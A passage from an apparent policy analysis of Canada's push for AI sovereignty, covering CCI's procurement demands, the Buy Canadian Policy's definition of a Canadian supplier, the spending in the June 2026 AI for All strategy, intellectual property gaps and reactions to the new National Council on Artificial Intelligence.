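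Because of this dependence, a foreign supplier might cut off a service, or a foreign government might obtain the data. Storing data in Canada does not fully prevent either. An American cloud company can switch off a data centre in Montreal as easily as one in Virginia. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities use legal orders to obtain data from companies under US jurisdiction, wherever those companies store it.

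CCI has sometimes blurred the distinction. When an MP asked what AI sovereignty meant, Perry first spoke of data stored and transferred in Canada, then raised the CLOUD Act and concluded that "we need to own it". That act does give CCI a reason to insist on ownership and not just local storage. But the Canadian vendor in the example above rents American servers, so its cloud supplier could still receive an American order. If the vendor has an office in New York, it may also come under US jurisdiction. CCI wants its members to sell in the United States, and the most successful of them will find it hardest to avoid being subject to American law.

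Hamza Jahangir, a vice-president at the American technology company Oracle, offered the committee a different approach. He said that sovereignty should rest on safeguards that customers can check, such as strong encryption, access controls, and audits. Oracle has data centres in Toronto and Montreal and plainly wants to keep its government customers. Still, encryption can protect data well if only the customer holds the keys, because the supplier then has nothing readable to hand over. AI makes this harder, since a model normally has to process text in readable form. Jahangir mentioned confidential computing, which protects data during processing. None of these safeguards would keep the service running if Oracle had to withdraw it.

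Ian Rae, who runs the Toronto computing company Aptum, proposed a compromise in his Task Force memo. Foreign cloud companies that provide critical services would have to hand operational authority to a Canadian entity. Canadians could then keep the service running in a dispute, at least until it needed new software or parts from abroad.

### Objections to buying Canadian

A Canadian preference could leave public servants with worse tools. Suppose the best available software would save a department $30 million in staff time and a Canadian product would save $27 million. Choosing the Canadian product would cost the department $3 million, more than the $2 million profit that Canada would keep. In a hospital, a weaker product could also harm patients. Perry accepted that Canada cannot yet build every layer of AI itself and asked for a "mostly Canadian" system, so the disagreement is about where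 to accept a weaker product.

Some of CCI's requests avoid this problem. Perry said that federal procurement favours large, established suppliers because small companies lack the time and staff to get through it. Ahdoot described another obstacle, in which a big American company designs a feature, Ottawa writes it into a call for tenders, and Canadian firms then need months to catch up. Shorter forms and earlier notice would help Canadian scale-ups without making anyone buy an inferior product, so Ottawa should try these changes first.

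Buying Canadian could also provoke retaliation from the United States. CCIA (2025), a US-based technology trade association, told the Canadian government that "interoperability with global norms" and light regulation would best preserve Canada's research edge, and warned against rules that fragment markets. Its members have an interest in keeping the Canadian market open. But CCI's members need the American market much more than American technology companies need Canada's, so retaliation could cost some of them more than they would earn from federal contracts.

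Canada could also protect critical services more cheaply through legislation. Marc Etienne Ouimette, a Task Force member who used to work on AI policy at Amazon Web Services, called a fully sovereign Canadian cloud "unattainable in the short or medium term". In August, experts quoted in *Push for sovereign AI in Canada masks the real issues* (Lowey, 2026) argued that Canada could address its concerns without building and owning all the technology. They said France and Germany use American cloud services but have passed laws to keep control.

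This could mean that hospitals, banks and power companies have exit plans, under which they keep copies of their data in formats other suppliers can read, reserve some capacity with a second supplier, and practise switching once a year. Such plans would do much to protect Canada from a sudden cut-off, at a fraction of the cost of a national cloud. They would not bring any profits or patents to Canada, so they address CCI's argument about security much better than its argument about wealth.

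The same experts doubted that the $2.3 billion in the government's AI strategy was enough to significantly increase the AI infrastructure that Canadians build, own and operate. If they are right, Ottawa will have to decide which services need a Canadian owner and which only need a way to switch providers.

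## What Ottawa delivered and how the council judged it

The Carney government started spending on AI before it had a strategy. Its November 2025 budget allocated $925.6 million to sovereign AI computing, but according to Research Money, Carbonneau pointed out that only $125 million of this was new. The rest was left over from a $2.4 billion AI package Ottawa announced a couple of years earlier. The budget also let the Canada Infrastructure Bank invest directly in AI and cloud infrastructure, and proposed an Office of Digital Transformation to lead the government's adoption of technology.

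CCI was happier about a tax credit. Under the Scientific Research and Experimental Development programme, a qualifying company could now claim a refundable 35% credit on its first $6 million of eligible spending, worth up to $2.1 million a year. The old limit was $3 million, although the previous government had already proposed raising it to $4.5 million. Companies receive a refundable credit even if they owe no tax, so it suits scale-ups that still lose money. The enhanced rate goes mostly to Canadian-controlled private corporations, so federal tax rules already treated companies differently depending on who controls them. CCI wanted federal purchasing rules to do the same.

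Bergen, then CCI's president, welcomed the budget as the start of a "serious conversation about economic sovereignty". But he warned in Digital Journal's *CCI* that without a plan to capture the returns, Canada would get "government spending, not strategic investment". Carbonneau called the budget a promising step but said it did more for physical assets than for companies built on patents and data. Perry said that scale comes from contracts, not announcements, and CCI planned to push for measurable targets for federal contracts with Canadian firms.

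### The Buy Canadian Policy

New federal purchasing rules took effect on 16 December 2025. Government of Canada (2025) said they would make Canada "its own best customer", which sounded much like CCI's request that May. Canadian suppliers now get extra points when they bid for federal contracts worth at least $25 million, and all bidders get points for Canadian content, such as local manufacturing or research. The government planned to lower the threshold to $5 million in spring 2026. The $25 million threshold did little for a scale-up with $8 million in sales, which would rarely bid for a contract worth three times its annual revenue.

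CCI's main objection was to the definition of a Canadian supplier. Osman (2025) reported in *Buy Canadian policy lets foreign-owned firms qualify as Canadian, Lightbound says* that a company only has to "actively operate" in Canada. It needs a real workplace in the country, a tax registration and tax filings, but not a Canadian headquarters or Canadian-controlled intellectual property. Many big American cloud companies qualify. Joël Lightbound, the procurement minister, said he was trying to favour Canadian content while still attracting foreign investment. Carbonneau answered that if the "branch-plant operations" of foreign giants could call themselves Canadian, wealth and intellectual property would "continue to leak out of Canada".

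In the earlier example of a $10 million contract, Lightbound's definition would treat the foreign-owned vendor with engineers in Canada just like the Canadian-owned one. The points for Canadian content may still lead foreign vendors to move work to Canada, but under the policy it makes no difference who receives the profit or owns any resulting patents.

The argument was still going on a year later, in November 2026, when the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank CCI helped launch, called for a better definition of a Canadian company in *Canadian Dupes* (2026). The institute noted that Canada already has ownership rules for airlines and telecommunications companies. Ottawa could presumably write similar rules for software suppliers, but a strict test might exclude Canadian scale-ups that have raised most of their money from American investors.

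### The money in AI for All

The June 2026 strategy set a target of 60% of businesses using AI by 2034, up from 12%. The 12% comes from Statistics Canada, which counted firms that used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Another 2.5% or so planned to start within the following year. To reach the target, adoption would have to rise by more than five percentage points a year, about twice that pace. The government also hopes for up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031 and a 3% increase in GDP, which it values at nearly $200 billion. In a roughly $3 trillion economy, 3% is about $90 billion a year, so the $200 billion presumably covers several years of gains.

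*Ottawa's AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026), a Globe and Mail article reposted by CFA, puts new spending at more than $2.3 billion. The strategy mixes new and old sums, which the table separates.

| Purpose | New in June 2026 | Existing programmes and earlier promises |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $700 million for the Compute Access Fund | more than $2 billion |
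| Growth capital | $500 million for the Canadian Tech Growth Fund | $1.75 billion for venture capital |
| Business adoption | $500 million through regional agencies | $500 million in financing from the Business Development Bank of Canada |
| Health projects and health data | $400 million | none |
| Turning research into companies | $130 million | none |
| AI safety, creative industries and school coding | $130 million | none |
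| Intellectual property | none | $159 million |
| Attracting talent | no sum given | $1.7 billion |

The new sums add up to $2.36 billion, which fits the reported total. The Compute Access Fund, the growth fund and the commercialization money make up $1.33 billion (56%) of that, and they go mainly to companies that build AI. This is surprising because most people read the strategy as a plan for adoption.

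Ottawa's targets cover adoption, jobs, GDP and training, but not how many Canadian AI companies grow large, what they export or which patents they own. Ottawa could meet its 60% adoption target entirely with American software.

### CCI's requests and the strategy

| What CCI wanted | What AI for All offers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Governments as first customers for Canadian AI | A promise to make Ottawa a "strategic anchor customer", with no budget or quota | Partly met |
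| A definition of "Canadian" based on ownership and control | Reliance on the Buy Canadian Policy, which admits foreign-owned firms | Absent |
| Easier access to growth capital | A $500 million fund that can take equity stakes | Met |
| Foreign investment judged by the patents and data Canada keeps | A welcome for foreign data centres that bring "clear benefits" | Absent |
| Canadian computing and cloud capacity | Cheaper computing for small firms, a public supercomputer and planned data centres | Partly met |
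| Access to good public data | Health data first, other sectors later | Partly met |
| Faster immigration for skilled workers | Quicker entry and a smoother path to permanent residency | Met |
| Intellectual property rules in every purchase and programme | Advice and funding for companies that want to protect their ideas | Absent |
| An independent innovation agency | A review of existing programmes | Absent |

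The strategy is vague on procurement, the issue that matters most to CCI. The Government of Canada promised to use its purchases to give domestic scale-ups the "revenue and validation" they need to export, which echoes Perry's argument about foreign buyers. But no rule or target requires a department to buy anything from a Canadian scale-up this year.

The plans for computing are more concrete. The government cited an estimate that Canada's commercial users will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030. It was finalizing partnerships on proposals that would supply 850 megawatts by that year, about 15% of the estimate, and could expand to 2.3 gigawatts. It expects large foreign cloud companies to supply much of the rest. Even if the plans succeed, many of CCI's members will probably still train and run their products on American servers in 2030.

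### Whether the strategy left out intellectual property

Critics said that AI for All neglected intellectual property. The lawyer Jim Hinton complained that it offered "no credible path" to owning the legal rights to AI technology, according to CFA. AI for All mentions "the prosperity that comes from owning what it invents" and includes $159 million for intellectual property, but all of that money came from the 2025 budget, which funded two programmes, ElevateIP and IP Assist.

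Such programmes help a company work out what it owns and apply for protection. Research Money reported that ElevateIP had reached more than 9,000 start-ups since 2022 and led to over 1,600 new applications for intellectual property rights. That is fewer than one application for every five companies, although many start-ups have nothing to patent and some applications may prove very valuable.

Neither programme sets rules for selling the patents to foreign companies. Some submissions to the Task Force had included requests for safeguards to keep publicly funded intellectual property in Canada, but AI for All contains none. This matters most for the $130 million that will help the three national AI institutes turn research into companies. If Carbonneau was roughly right that foreign firms own most of the rights from the first AI strategy, Ottawa is putting more money into the same system on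 the same terms. It could have required companies that use the money to offer their patents to Canadian buyers first, or to repay the grant if they sell them abroad.

Ownership rules also make a start-up worth less to its investors, because it cannot sell freely to Google or Microsoft, and some founders would respond by incorporating in Delaware. These drawbacks may help explain why the government chose advice and subsidies, but they don't resolve the complaint that taxpayers fund inventions and foreigners then own them.

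Paul Deegan, president of the publishers' group News Media Canada, criticized the strategy for never using the word "copyright". Publishers want payment or protection when AI companies use their articles, while CCI is mainly concerned with patents and data that its members could own.

### Judgments on the strategy

Carbonneau responded for CCI on the day of the launch. In CFJC Today's *Quick Quotes* (2026), he said the strategy had "some promising measures" but fell short of a clear and focused plan to help innovators build, scale and compete globally. He counted better access to capital among the useful parts. In BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy draws mixed reviews from across tech ecosystem*, he added that the strategy "spreads its priorities broadly" and lacks a clear enough road map for growing companies that create and keep value in Canada.

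CCI's criticism that there is no road map is fair, since none of the targets concerns Canadian companies. Its complaint about focus is weaker, because its own *A Mandate to Innovate* made recommendations for 12 ministries. Still, the government's five priority sectors (health, energy and natural resources, transportation, agriculture, and manufacturing and robotics) cover so much of the economy that choosing them rules out very little.

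Solomon sees this breadth as a virtue. In the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), he said the strategy was about seizing opportunities and "ensuring no one is left behind", and that its benefits should reach every region. The government also has an economic argument for putting adoption first. The Prime Minister of Canada warned at the launch that slow adoption could drive start-ups abroad and leave critical parts of the industry under foreign control. Canadian AI companies do need customers, and they may move to the United States if they find none at home.

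Louis Têtu, executive chairman of the Quebec software company Coveo and a Task Force member, agreed, saying "The more you use something, the more you can improve it". This helps Canadian vendors only if Canadians use their products. Daniel Wigdor, who runs the Toronto company AXL, feared that the strategy would train people to be "good customers of the American mega brands".

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, thought the $500 million growth fund would help fill a crucial gap and keep start-ups in Canada. According to the strategy, nearly 70% of Canadian-led start-ups end up headquartered abroad. Gomez had a stake in the strategy, which praises Cohere at length and promises to support Canadian foundation models. Bergen, by then speaking for investors, also liked the measures and said that "done right" they could attract more private money.

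Balsillie was much harsher than CCI. He called the strategy a "Christmas list of money and aspiration" that repeated a decade of failed policy, and added, "Hype, spray and pray is not a strategy." Carbonneau and Balsillie both found it unfocused, but Carbonneau thought some measures would work.

Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada made the more practical objection that founders already struggle to navigate more than 130 innovation programmes, and the strategy adds about a dozen. The CCIC's *Canada’s AI Strategy Rightly Targets Adoption, but Funding Alone Won’t Get Results* (2026) agreed with the government's goal but not its methods. Statistics Canada found that 78% of firms without AI do not see how it would benefit what they sell. A subsidy makes AI cheaper for these firms without showing them what to use it for.

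In *Executing AI for All*, a memo for the C.D. Howe Institute, Naglie (2026) argued that the outcome depended on execution. Naglie, a former policy adviser at Ontario's finance ministry, thought a well-designed strategy could turn Canada's research lead into "durable capability". On this view, June was too early for a verdict, and the design of each fund mattered more than its size.

### A new council and a security policy

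Carney named a National Council on Artificial Intelligence on 2 October 2026 to advise on how the strategy should develop, including on adoption, national champions and sovereign infrastructure. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 13 members, none from CCI's staff. They include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and, ex officio, Patrick Pichette.

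The list also seems to include no chief executive of a Canadian scale-up, the kind of person CCI represents. Michelle Zatlyn co-founded Cloudflare, an American company, and Jordan Jacobs co-founded the investment firm Radical Ventures. Investors such as Jacobs and Pichette may well own shares in CCI's member companies, which would give those companies an indirect voice. CCI had Bergen on the earlier Task Force but has no such seat on the new council, though it can still directly lobby the ministers and departments that make the decisions.

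Ottawa released an economic security policy later that month. Kervin (2026), in *What Canada's new security policy means for innovators*, reported that the policy put economic security at the centre of decisions about innovation, but that Canadian innovators wanted to know who would own the technology. A security test might stop a hostile state from buying a Canadian AI company but let an American firm buy it, which would still move ownership out of Canada.

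### What Ottawa had carried out by December 2026

The largest known investment so far went to Cohere. By the end of October the government had a $1.6 billion stake in the company, which came with a promise that Cohere would stay Canadian, according to Digital Journal. The stake is more than three times the size of the growth fund for promising start-ups. It gives taxpayers a share of any profits, so it does more for value capture than a grant would. The value of the promise largely depends on whether Ottawa can enforce it if a foreign buyer makes a very good offer. Pichette's firm, a major investor in Cohere, also stands to benefit from the government's support.

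Ottawa was also expanding its AI support across the Prairies. On 5 November the 2026 budget added tax breaks for technology executives and investors. McIntyre (2026) reported in *Tech CEOs and investors get big tax breaks in a Liberal budget* that its Canada Growth Incentive is meant to "level the playing field" for entrepreneurs who wanted an answer to an American programme. *AI for All* had promised that the finance department would look for ways to get people to reinvest their gains in Canadian AI start-ups by that budget. The incentive seems to be part of the same effort to keep founders and their money in the country.

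There is much less evidence of purchases from Canadian companies. *Support for Canadian AI is already part of public-sector policies* (Kervin, 2026) reports that 76% of public servants in a KPMG survey published in October said their organization's policy favours buying AI from Canadian firms whenever possible. These answers describe stated policy, not contracts. A department with such a policy could still buy all its AI from American companies if it finds no suitable Canadian product. Some respondents may also have counted the Canadian branch of a foreign firm as Canadian.

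When the Buy Canadian Policy began, the procurement department did not track the share of contracts that went to domestic firms. Osman reported that an analysis of the department's data suggested 91% of recent contracts had gone to companies with Canadian addresses. Ste-Marie had told the industry committee that half of federal spending on digital services went to foreign companies or their subsidiaries. The two figures cover different purchases, and they also treat subsidiaries differently, since a foreign company's subsidiary with an office in Ottawa would count as Canadian in the first and foreign in the second. Lightbound admitted that the government had no baseline under the new rules either, so it will struggle to show that they have increased purchases from Canadian suppliers.
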